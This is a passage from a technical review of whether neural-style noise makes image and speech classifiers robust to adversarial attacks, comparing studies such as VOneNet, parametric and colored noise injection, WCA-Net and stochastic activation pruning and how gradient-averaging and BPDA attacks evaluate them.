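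If e is 0.9 and the network recognizes the clean sound on 80% of passes, it must recognize the attacked sound on at least 70%. This bound holds however the attacker found the perturbation, so better gradients would help only if they led to a perturbation with less overlap.

For Gaussian noise of equal size in every unit, the overlap depends only on the distance d between the centers of the two clouds:

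$$e = 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The cochleagram has 82,290 values. If an attack shifts every value by 0.0002, the distance d is 0.0002 × √82,290, or 0.057. With σ = 0.125, e is 0.82, and the noise hides most of the change. If the shift is 0.001 per value, e falls to 0.25. That shift is less than a hundredth of the noise in any one unit, but the later layers can combine evidence from all the units. Overlap can therefore protect a network well against one attack budget but poorly against one only a few times larger.

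Dapello and colleagues estimated the overlap by training a linear support vector machine classifier on 80% of the responses and testing it on the rest. They used ten sounds and ten ImageNet images with 5,000 samples each, and 20 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 samples each. In all three networks, the overlap shrank as the attacks grew stronger and accuracy fell.

The trend supports their explanation, but the test probably overstates the overlap. A linear classifier trained on a limited number of samples may miss differences that the best possible classifier would find. For the speech network and VOneResNet50, the researchers also reduced the activations to 5,000 dimensions by random projection. This typically makes d/σ about four times smaller for the 82,290-value cochleagram. In the example with a shift of 0.001 per value, the projection would raise e from 0.25 to 0.78. Overlap could therefore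 provide much less protection than the measurements suggest.

### Why noise lowers clean accuracy

Noise that hides a perturbation also hides some of the difference between classes. Suppose an attack moves the center of a cloud by 0.1, while the centers for two different words are 1 apart. The formula above then gives these overlaps:

| Noise standard deviation | Clean and attacked versions of one word | Two different words |
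|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Robust accuracy peaks at an intermediate noise level because the noise has to hide the perturbation while leaving the word recognizable. Raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.25 hides much more of the perturbation and makes the words only slightly harder to tell apart, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 1.00 hides hardly any more and makes the words much harder to tell apart.

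Dapello and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network that had V1 filters and Gaussian noise. They trained it with noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 10, while the average response was 0.42. Their attack averaged 64 gradients at each of 64 PGD steps, or 4,096 per image, which made it stronger than the one in their speech experiments. As the noise grew, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

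For Poisson-like noise, the researchers multiplied the variance by a factor that they increased from one network to the next. Robust accuracy rose and then leveled off instead of eventually declining. They suggested the reason is that the noise scales with each unit's response, so a silent unit stays almost silent however large the factor is. The pattern of active and silent units could then still identify the image when the noise is strong.

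### Equal-sized Gaussian noise in VOneNet

The speech network shows that noise can help without following Poisson statistics. Dapello and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the Poisson-like noise in VOneResNet50 with Gaussian noise that had the same standard deviation in every unit. They set that standard deviation to the average response of all VOneBlock units to a reference set of natural images, then trained the network on ImageNet.

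They attacked both versions on 5,000 images, using 64 PGD steps of size ε/8 with eight gradients per step. The Gaussian version was only slightly less robust and had similar clean accuracy. They concluded that the gain in robustness doesn't require Poisson-like noise.

The small difference may come from the amount of noise. VOneNet's Poisson-like noise has an average variance equal to the average response, 0.324 spikes, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.324 has a variance of 0.105. By this estimate, the Gaussian version had about a third as much noise. The capacity measurements are consistent with this. Immediately after the noise, capacity was 0.27 in the Gaussian version and 0.13 in the original, so the Gaussian version's clouds were smaller.

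This result also helps explain why equal-sized noise, which was much weaker than the Poisson-like noise, gave almost no protection in Su and Kempe's VOneNet on CIFAR-10. The amount of noise seems to matter more than whether it follows the statistics of real neurons. If so, the success of noisy networks is only weak evidence that biological variability evolved for robustness or has that effect in the brain.

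### Random preprocessing and plain PGD

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about randomness in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), which studied random changes to the input. They first tested whether attackers had needed to average gradients to break earlier defenses. They took five defenses that other researchers had broken with averaging, used only one random draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

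| Defense | Gradients with averaging | Attack success | Gradients without averaging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random removal of activations | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection of attacks | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

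Averaging was almost unnecessary because PGD's many steps already average over the noise to some extent. Random removal of activations, the closest of the five to neural noise, failed completely against 500 steps that each used a single random draw. The discontinuous activation function is not itself random, but the original attack on it had averaged gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the image.

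Plain PGD worked less well against stronger noise. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 16 times the attacker's budget of 8/255. They tried to make the network choose one particular wrong class. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 single-draw steps and 40.3% when it took 100 steps, averaging ten draws at each. Single-draw attacks worked best with small steps, while averaging allowed larger ones. The noise in VOneNet and the speech network is also strong, so plain PGD may not be enough to evaluate them.

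### The argument that tolerance removes protection

Strong randomness creates a different problem for the defender, because an ordinary network classifies heavily distorted images badly. Developers therefore train the network on images that have gone through the same random processing. Gao and colleagues argued that this training removes the protection. A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation t if

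$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$$

for every image x and every random setting θ. The transformation then has no effect on the network's answers, so it cannot protect them. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about the work, they wrote that teaching a model to recognize processed inputs is essentially teaching it to ignore the processing.

They proved a version of this claim for a simple problem with two classes, labeled −1 and +1. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centered on its label. Without a defense, the best classifier uses the sign of the input. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1, which shifts and scatters the inputs. Training then moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift. A majority vote over many draws removes the scatter and restores the original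 classifier.

Gao and colleagues measured robustness as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack. The third column below gives this measure for a budget of 1. The last two columns, calculated with the same formulas, give robust accuracy in the usual sense, as a share of all inputs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
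|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| Random number added, old threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| Random number added, new threshold | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the defense helps at first and then loses its benefit as the classifier learns to tolerate it, but it never improves robust accuracy, the usual measure. At a budget of 1, robust accuracy is 50% in every row, so the share of surviving answers changes only because clean accuracy does. At a budget of 0.5, the defense lowers robust accuracy, and the classifier recovers part of the loss as it learns to tolerate the defense.

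Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of random preprocessing to the errors it introduces, and contrast it with the inherent robustness that adversarial training provides. But the theorem does not show that learning to tolerate noise makes a network worse under attack in the usual sense.

### Networks before and after learning to tolerate noise

To test the argument on real networks, Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations, such as blurring and swirling, to Imagenette images. They attacked a 34-layer network before and after training it further on transformed images. The extra training raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

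Gaussian pixel noise gave a different result. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports CIFAR-10 results for four noise levels. The attacker again tried to force one particular wrong class, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 gradients at each of 100 steps.

| Noise standard deviation | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
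|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

At every noise level, the attack succeeded more often after the network had learned to tolerate the noise, as Gao and colleagues predicted. But before this training, the networks with the three highest noise levels were close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing. The attack could not steer their answers because the answers hardly depended on the image. With noise of 0.25, clean accuracy before this training was 14.7%. Accuracy on attacked images could be no higher, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. After training, clean accuracy was 77.9%, and the attack reached its target class 29.5% of the time. The trained network probably classified many more attacked images correctly, even though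 the attack succeeded more often.

Among the trained networks, those with more noise were harder to steer but less accurate on clean inputs. Dapello and colleagues found the same tradeoff at noise levels below their best one. Gao and colleagues did not turn the noise off after training, so their results do not show how much of the resistance came from the weights.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

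Dapello and colleagues held that training with noise builds robustness, while Gao and colleagues held that randomness stops protecting a network once the network learns to tolerate it. They disagree mostly because they made different comparisons. Dapello and colleagues started with a noise-free network and added noise during training. Gao and colleagues started with a network that test-time noise had already made inaccurate, then trained it to tolerate that noise.

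Gao and colleagues' simple problem also leaves out the benefit that Dapello and colleagues reported. With one input number, training can only move the threshold, and because neural noise averages to zero, the threshold would not need to move. A real network has many features, and noise can change which ones it relies on.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier uses two features. The first has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can erase the difference between the class means in the second while barely affecting the first. The best linear classifier for clean data gives the second feature ten times as much weight as the first, because its values are ten times smaller. If the training data contain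 independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature, the noise swamps the second feature, and the best classifier gives that feature only about half the weight of the first.

| Training and test conditions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.1% | 73.8% |
| Test-time noise only | 64.9% | 56.8% |
| Training noise only | 85.2% | 81.6% |
| Training and test-time noise | 82.0% | 78.4% |

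Training noise raises robust accuracy by 7.8 points, and the gain is real because the classifier is linear and the attack is the worst possible one. The noise also lowers clean accuracy by 6.9 points, because the classifier gives up most of the information in a fragile but useful feature. Noisy networks therefore lose clean accuracy both because training noise discourages fragile features and because test-time noise blurs the remaining ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) still lists this loss among the open problems for random preprocessing, along with resistance to attacks that average over the randomness.

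The two papers disagree about how far the case against randomness extends. Gao and colleagues mainly studied preprocessing and said they could not comment on the effectiveness of other random defenses, but they believed their findings might apply to all of them. The speech network's robustness with its noise turned off is evidence against that broader claim, because it cannot depend on randomness at test time. Where the noise is added may also matter. In the VOneNet experiments, pixel noise gave ResNet50 almost no protection, while noise on V1 responses gave a large gain.

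In the two-feature example, test-time noise lowers robust accuracy whether or not the classifier trained with noise, but in the speech network it raised it. Real networks have curved decision boundaries, and noise may push an attacked input out of a narrow region where the network makes a mistake. PGD may also have been less effective against the noisy network than against the noise-free one. Testing the noisy speech network on perturbations made with its noise turned off would help distinguish these explanations. If those perturbations did more damage than the ones made with averaged gradients, a weak attack would explain part of the measured gain.

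## Correlated noise modeled on cortical variability

VOneNet and the speech network draw noise separately for each unit, but neurons in cortex often fluctuate together. Several groups have therefore built networks with correlated noise, which can be stronger in some directions of activation space than in others. The groups disagree about which directions should get the noise. Theories of cortex suggest keeping it away from the boundary between classes, but most of the defenses add it in the directions that attacks push.

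### Noise correlations and harmless directions

A noise correlation is the correlation between two neurons' responses over repeated showings of the same stimulus. The covariance matrix C of a population has each neuron's variance on its diagonal and the covariance between each pair of neurons off the diagonal. The variance along any unit vector u is $u^{\top}Cu$.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8. Their responses mostly rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which both increase and 0.2 along the direction in which one increases and the other decreases. If two stimuli produce mean responses 2 units apart, the best possible classifier makes errors on 22.8% of trials when the means differ along the first direction and 1.3% when they differ along the second. With independent noise of the same total variance, the error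 rate is 15.9% for both directions.

In *The Role of Neural Variability in Supporting Few-shot Generalization in Cortex*, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025) propose that cortex uses variability in its responses to learn from few examples. In their model, the best noise has the same shape as the natural variation within a class. If noise moves the response to one dog toward the responses to other dogs, a few examples can teach the network about the whole class. When an animal distinguishes only two classes, the noise should be infinitesimal in the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. It should also shrink in all directions as the animal sees more examples.

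Recordings from mouse visual cortex agree with these predictions. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Neuronal Noise in Cortex Help Generalization?*, showed mice several movie clips and found that the noise aligned better with changes within a clip than with changes outside it. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *The Variability of Representations in Mice and Humans Changes with Learning*, found that weeks of familiarity with a set of images reduced the variability without changing its shape. When the mice switched from passive viewing to a task, the variability shrank only along the direction that mattered for the task. In humans, by contrast, attention mainly strengthened the response to the attended category. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues called the link to generalization speculative.

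Some of this structure may not be noise, since Ressmeyer and colleagues traced nearly all the shared variability in marmosets to small eye movements. The theory also concerns generalization, which is a different problem from adversarial attacks. An attack succeeds by pushing the activations across the decision boundary. The proposed noise has no variance in that direction, so it cannot mask the attack and could help only by changing what the later layers learn. Noise that does vary in that direction can mask attacks, but it also causes errors on clean images.

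### Learning how much noise to add

Learned noise began without correlations. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let a network learn the strength of its own noise. To each value v in a layer, they added Gaussian noise,

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of all the values in that layer and α is a learned number. By default, each layer has one α and the noise goes on the weights, but they also tried activations and inputs.

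Ordinary training reduced every α to 0.009 or less, because noise makes the training images harder to classify. The resulting network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with adversarial training and kept the noise on while they generated the adversarial examples. Several early layers then learned substantial noise, with α as high as 0.77, while α stayed near zero in most later layers.

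They tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a seven-step PGD attack with one noise draw per step. All the networks below were adversarially trained.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No noise in training or testing | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Noise on weights, left on for testing | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| Noise on weights, turned off for testing | 85.48% | 31.45% |
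| Noise on activations, left on for testing | 85.22% | 43.83% |
| Noise on activations, turned off for testing | 85.20% | 33.93% |

With the noise turned off, these networks were less robust than the network trained without noise. Training with noise had made the weights more robust in VOneNet and the speech network, but here it seems to have made them less robust. This is probably because the noise also disrupted the attack during training, so the network learned from weaker adversarial examples. That would also explain the slightly higher clean accuracy. The effect depends on the network, since a 56-layer version kept 41.6% accuracy under attack with its noise off, compared with 40.1% for adversarial training alone.

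Rakin and colleagues denied that random gradients were the main cause of the improvement. Their defense passed the five-sign checklist and still beat ordinary adversarial training after 100 attack steps that each used a single noise draw. But in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, averaging the gradient over noise draws reversed that ranking in all 16 PGD comparisons, across two architectures, two budgets and several ways of sharing α. For example, with noise on the activations and a budget of 4/255, averaging lowered the defense's accuracy from 55.12% to 42.64%, below the 50.94% for adversarial training without noise.

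*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also casts doubt on adding noise at a single layer, because it reports that high robustness required noise in every layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at test time reduced a network's accuracy to chance unless the network had also been trained with noise.

### Learning which values should vary together

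Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extended the method to correlated noise, often called colored noise. A full covariance matrix for every weight in a layer would be enormous, so they used

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^{\top}.$$

Λ is diagonal and gives each weight independent noise. V has only five columns, each describing one pattern in which many weights vary together. The network learned both matrices during adversarial training.

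In the same 20-layer setting, colored noise on the weights raised accuracy under seven-step PGD to 48.84%, 2.7 points higher than the 46.11% in their rerun of parametric noise injection. Clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points, from 82.84% to 78.48%. With a wider network, the gain under PGD was 2.4 points and clean accuracy hardly changed.

Seven steps were far too few, however. With many more, the 20-layer network's accuracy leveled off at about 33%. The paper treats this leveling off as evidence against obfuscation, but it reports no attack that averages gradients. NAttack, which uses only a network's outputs, left accuracy at 48.91% with colored noise and 33.17% with adversarial training alone. It lowered accuracy more than seven-step PGD did on the noise-free network, but not on the noisy one. Noise can evidently hamper attacks that don't use the network's gradients, because they have to compare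 fluctuating outputs.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, dropped adversarial training altogether. Their WCA-Net adds noise z just before the final layer, whose class scores are

$$h(x) = W\big(f(x)+z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

Here f(x) is the output of all the earlier layers. Training learns the full covariance Σ and rewards noise that lines up with the weight vectors in W. For two classes with a single weight vector w, they proved that an attack raises the probability of an error by at most

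$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}},$$

where Δ limits how much the attack can change the score without noise. The weight vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary in the space of f(x), so the method puts noise exactly where the theory of cortex would remove it.

The bound can shrink without making the network more useful. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and the attack reduces that lead by 2. With a noise standard deviation of 1 along w, accuracy on this image falls from 84% to 16%. With a standard deviation of 4, it falls only from 60% to 40%. In both cases, a majority vote over many passes would be correct before the attack and wrong after it.

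WCA-Net nevertheless had 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept 71.4% under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, with each step averaged over 50 noise draws. A version with independent noise kept 55.9%, and the undefended network kept 3.9%.

Other results in the same paper make these figures doubtful. Against a stronger version of PGD, accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 69.7% as the budget grew from 1/255 to 16/255, a smaller drop than such a large increase should cause. At 8/255, accuracy was 71.2% under PGD but 49.0% under the Square attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients. On the undefended network, PGD was the stronger attack. Square may have benefited from chance errors over its many queries, since it already reduced WCA-Net's accuracy to 51.7% at 1/255. But a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is one of the five warning signs, and Eustratiadis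 and colleagues checked for it using only attacks on a few pixels.

In one control experiment, they trained a network without noise, froze its weights and then learned only the noise. This network kept 41.6% accuracy under PGD, though its weights should have been about as fragile as the undefended network's. Because z averages to zero, the average class scores equal those of the network without noise, and an attacker can compute the gradient of these scores in one backward pass, with no sampling error. An image that fools the noise-free network therefore also fools the average, so the extra accuracy must come from single noisy passes that happen to classify the image correctly or from an attack that optimized a poor loss.

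### Smoothing over nearby images

Two years later, much of the same team broke down a large part of WCA-Net's advantage. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argued that noisy defenses can leave the loss rugged even after the attacker averages over the noise. The gradient at one image may then be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. They averaged over m randomly shifted copies of the image as well as n noise draws:

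$$g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(h^{(j)}(x+\eta_i),y\big).$$

Each shift η is small Gaussian noise added to the pixels, and $h^{(j)}$ is the network with its jth noise draw. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after ten attack steps, with 16 noise draws, 16 shifted images, or both.

| Gradient at each step | Parametric noise injection | WCA-Net |
|---|---|---|
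| One noise draw, one image | 50.6% | 72.0% |
| 16 noise draws | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| 16 shifted images | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 noise draws for each of 16 shifted images | 34.8% | 53.3% |

With 100 steps, adding smoothing lowered accuracy from 31.4% to 13.7% for parametric noise injection and from 58.6% to 37.6% for WCA-Net, so averaging over noise alone clearly did not find the strongest attack. It is less clear that smoothing helps beyond adding computation, because the combined attack used 256 gradients per step and each single method used 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried each method separately with 32 samples, and neither matched the combination, but each still used only an eighth of the combined attack's computation.

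In a later paper, *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma, Dong and Xu made random gradients an explicit goal. They learned random weights but set a minimum noise level so that gradients from different draws would be dissimilar. Without this minimum, an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 kept 54.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 58.93% under a one-step attack. With it, the network kept 69.48% and 66.49%, so the one-step attack had become the stronger one. Their attack algorithm uses one noise draw for all its steps and then tests the image on a new draw, so extra steps may overfit to the first draw.

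### Noise shaped by the effect of attacks

Preble and colleagues took the structure of the noise from the network's own responses. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Modify the images, for example with an attack, and record how the activations at one chosen layer change.
3. Compute the covariance of these changes and rescale its trace, the total variance over all units, to a chosen noise strength.
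4. Add noise with this covariance at that layer and retrain all the layers after it for ten epochs.

If a(x) is the layer's response to a clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the modified version, the covariance before rescaling is

$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big[a(\tilde{x})-a(x)\big].$$

They compared noise with this full covariance to two simpler kinds of the same total strength. Diagonal noise keeps a separate variance for each unit but removes the correlations, and identity noise gives every unit the same variance. The main experiments used a convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. The table shows accuracy under attacks with ε = 0.16, or about 41/255. AutoPGD is the version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

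| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| One gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Correlations helped a lot under the two strongest attacks, but diagonal and identity noise did better at small budgets. Noise worked best in early layers, although in the first convolutional layer the simpler kinds did better against weak and moderate attacks.

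Noise with a covariance computed from one attack often protected against others as well. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) helps explain why. It measured the covariance of the pixel changes that attacks made to CIFAR-10 images and found almost the same structure for PGD and the one-step attack, so noise fitted to one would cover much of the other.

Full covariance also has an advantage because it can put more of the same total variance in the direction of an attack. Suppose a layer has 100 units, the total noise variance is 2, and an attack shifts the activations by 1 in one direction. Identity noise has a variance of only 0.02 in that direction, so the clean and attacked responses hardly overlap. If the full covariance puts half its variance there, the standard deviation is 1, and the overlap measure from the speech experiments rises from nearly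 0 to 0.62.

This extra disturbance also hurts performance. Clean accuracy fell as Preble and colleagues increased the noise, and the training loss was consistently higher when the noise had a full covariance matrix derived from attacks than when the matrix was diagonal or the identity. They concluded that they had not found the ideal shape, which would have the least variance perpendicular to the decision boundary. But noise of that shape would also hide less of an attack.

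Adversarial training was more effective, keeping 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for full-covariance noise. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the input image also generally worked better than structured noise at low and medium budgets, and combining the two could do better than either alone. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept. It needs matched pairs of clean and modified images, and they do not suggest that the brain estimates its noise this way.

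They repeated the experiment with a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Without noise, it had over 98% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then added noise after its first block. At the best noise strength for each attack budget, full-covariance noise gave significantly higher accuracy under PGD than the simpler kinds of noise, at both 4/255 and 8/255. The best strength was four times as large at 8/255 as at 4/255, and clean accuracy again fell as the noise grew. Each condition had only four runs, and the test did not include adversarial training.

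### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over noise draws in either the main text or the appendix. The appendix lists the attacks, all from a standard software toolbox, and gives only the budget for each. Gradients from a single draw may not be enough to attack a model with noise this strong.

The comparison with identity noise does not rule out the same problem. Full-covariance noise disturbs the later layers more, which may both hide more of the attack and make the gradients more random. Either effect could produce the gap between 33% and 4%.

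The Square attack was much weaker than PGD, but this is only slight evidence that PGD's gradients were useful. Square doesn't use gradients, so it should have done better than PGD if the gradients were useless. However, noise weakens Square too, because it keeps a random patch only if the loss seems to rise, and one noisy evaluation can easily be wrong about that. Without noise, Square left 6% accuracy and the single gradient step left 16%, but identity noise reversed their order, with Square leaving 59% and the gradient step 35%.

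Tests on ordinary image changes give better evidence that the network learned something useful, because they involve no gradients. When Preble and colleagues computed the covariance from rotated images, accuracy on strongly rotated images was 63%, compared with 28% without noise. When they computed it from images with parts randomly covered, accuracy on such images was 78%, compared with 46%. This fits the theory that noise along natural variations helps a network generalize. But the benefit mostly disappeared when the test used a different kind of change from the one used to compute the covariance, and none of these changes was chosen to cause an error.

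A decisive test would run PGD on the full, diagonal, identity and noise-free networks at ε = 0.1 and 0.16, increasing the number of fresh noise draws averaged at each step from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000 until accuracy stopped falling. It should average the class scores before computing the loss, use small steps and several restarts, and evaluate each final image on many new draws. Because the noise enters at one layer, the attacker can run the earlier layers once per step, average the gradients at the noisy layer and backpropagate a single gradient to the pixels. This takes much less compute than attacking a network with noise throughout.

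The evaluator should also attack each network with its noise turned off, then test the resulting images with the noise on. If the 33% accuracy with correlated noise fell close to the 4% with identity noise under any of these attacks, the apparent benefit of correlations would have been mostly due to a weak attack. If it stayed near 33%, either the noise would be masking the perturbations or retraining would have made the layers more robust. Measuring accuracy with the noise off would help show which.

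## Two randomized defenses broken with gradients from a simpler model

An attack computed with the noise turned off can break a noisy network even when an attack that averages gradients over the noise fails. Averaged gradients failed against the correct version of stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a defense that randomly silences neurons, but gradients from the same network without pruning reduced SAP's accuracy almost to zero. A simplified gradient also helped break Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a later defense that adds noise to its input and combines predictions from many layers.

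### Silencing neurons at random

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) based their randomized defense on game theory rather than biology. They treated attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which each side's best strategy generally involves randomness.

In each layer, SAP draws r units at random with replacement, favoring units with large activations. It silences every unit that it never draws and scales up the rest. For a unit with activation $h_j$, the rule is

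$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^{r}, \qquad \hat{h}_j = \begin{cases} h_j/q_j & \text{if drawn at least once}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance of drawing unit $j$ on one try, and $q_j$ is the chance that it survives. Dividing by $q_j$ keeps the average output equal to $h_j$. Dhillon and colleagues' main version sets $r$ to the number of units in the layer. In a wide layer, a unit with average activation then survives 63% of the time, and one with three times the average survives 95%. A unit with a tenth of the average survives about 10% of the time, and its activation is then multiplied by 10.5.

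The variance of this noise is roughly proportional to the activation when a unit is weakly active, as with Poisson-like noise, but the noise almost disappears when the unit is strongly active.

SAP works on a network that has already been trained, and Dhillon and colleagues did not retrain it. The weights are unchanged, so any added robustness must come from the noise at test time. On CIFAR-10, the noise also lowered the clean accuracy of a 20-layer network from 89.8% to 83.3%.

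They attacked this network with steps of one brightness level, averaging ten gradients per step. They also tested it on images made by attacking the unpruned network.

| Budget | Unpruned network | SAP, averaged gradients | SAP, images made on the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At 4/255, averaged gradients lowered SAP's accuracy by 6.6 points from its clean level, while images made without any knowledge of the pruning lowered it by 32.5 points. The averaged attack was therefore missing adversarial examples. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and explained that gradients through SAP are noisier and take much more computation. The attack also took only four steps at the largest of these budgets.

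### A broken copy of the defense

In their 2018 survey, Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with expectation over transformation, averaging ten gradients per step. They reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). SAP seemed to be a simple case of a noisy defense that fails once the attacker averages over the noise.

Two years later, SAP's lead developer and one of its attackers jointly corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They found that the attackers had reimplemented the defense incorrectly. SAP is supposed to average its outputs over many forward passes, but the reimplementation used only one. A single pass is less accurate, so Carlini, who wrote the reimplementation, had doubled r to recover the published clean accuracy of about 83%.

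Doubling r cuts the standard deviation of the noise in a unit with average activation from 76% of the activation to 40%. The attack had therefore broken a network with about half the intended noise in a typical unit.

Dhillon and Carlini restored the original r and averaged 100 passes for each prediction. The 2018 attack no longer worked, and the defense kept the accuracy its developers had claimed. At a budget of 0.031, the attack made the network choose a particular wrong class less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps.

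They then looked for signs of gradient obfuscation by making adversarial images on the unpruned network and testing them on SAP. These images produced the chosen wrong class 70% of the time. This result led them to attack SAP directly with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), running the image forward through the pruned network but computing the gradient as if no pruning had occurred. Accuracy at 0.031 fell to 0.1%.

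BPDA probably did better than transferring images because it used the defended network's own output at every step. An attack on the unpruned network alone largely stops changing an image once that network chooses the target class, even if the SAP network does not. With BPDA, the loss stays high until the pruned network also chooses that class.

### Why more averaging did not help

Dhillon and Carlini said that SAP behaves much like the unpruned network but makes the attacker's optimization difficult. The difficulty may come from the sampling rule. A unit's survival probability $q_j$ rises with its activation, which depends on the image, but backpropagation through a particular draw treats the unit's survival as fixed.

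Suppose the attacker's software differentiates through both parts of $h_j/q_j$. Its average derivative over all draws is

$$q_j\,\frac{d}{dh_j}\left(\frac{h_j}{q_j}\right) = 1-\frac{h_j}{q_j}\frac{dq_j}{dh_j}.$$

The correct value is 1, because the average output is $h_j$. If the layer's total activity is held fixed, the formula gives 0.84 for a unit with three times the average activation, 0.42 for an average unit and 0.05 for a unit with a tenth of the average. These errors would remain even with unlimited draws. Poisson spike counts cause the same problem.

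Doubling r raises the value for an average unit from 0.42 to 0.69. The faulty copy may therefore have given the attacker more accurate gradients as well as less noise. This explanation depends on how the attack was programmed, because the errors would disappear if the software treated $q_j$ as a constant. Gradients through SAP can also explode when $q_j$ is close to zero. Athalye and colleagues had to fix this problem before their attack would run.

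The same calculation may explain a result that puzzled SAP's developers, Dhillon and colleagues. They also tried Gaussian noise on the activations and dropout, which drops every unit with the same probability, but neither made the network noticeably more robust. Dropout's survival probability does not depend on the activation, so the average derivative is correct. It is also correct with Gaussian noise of fixed size. SAP may have looked better than these methods because it damaged the attacker's gradients more.

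So a defense can withstand an attack that averages gradients over many noise samples and still have almost no robustness. Attacking with the noise-free gradient can reveal this weakness, but VOneNet's controls did not try it on the noisy network. This gradient does not always make an attack stronger. Dhillon and Carlini warned that BPDA often makes attacks worse because it deliberately uses the wrong gradient.

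### Noisy copies of an image at several resolutions

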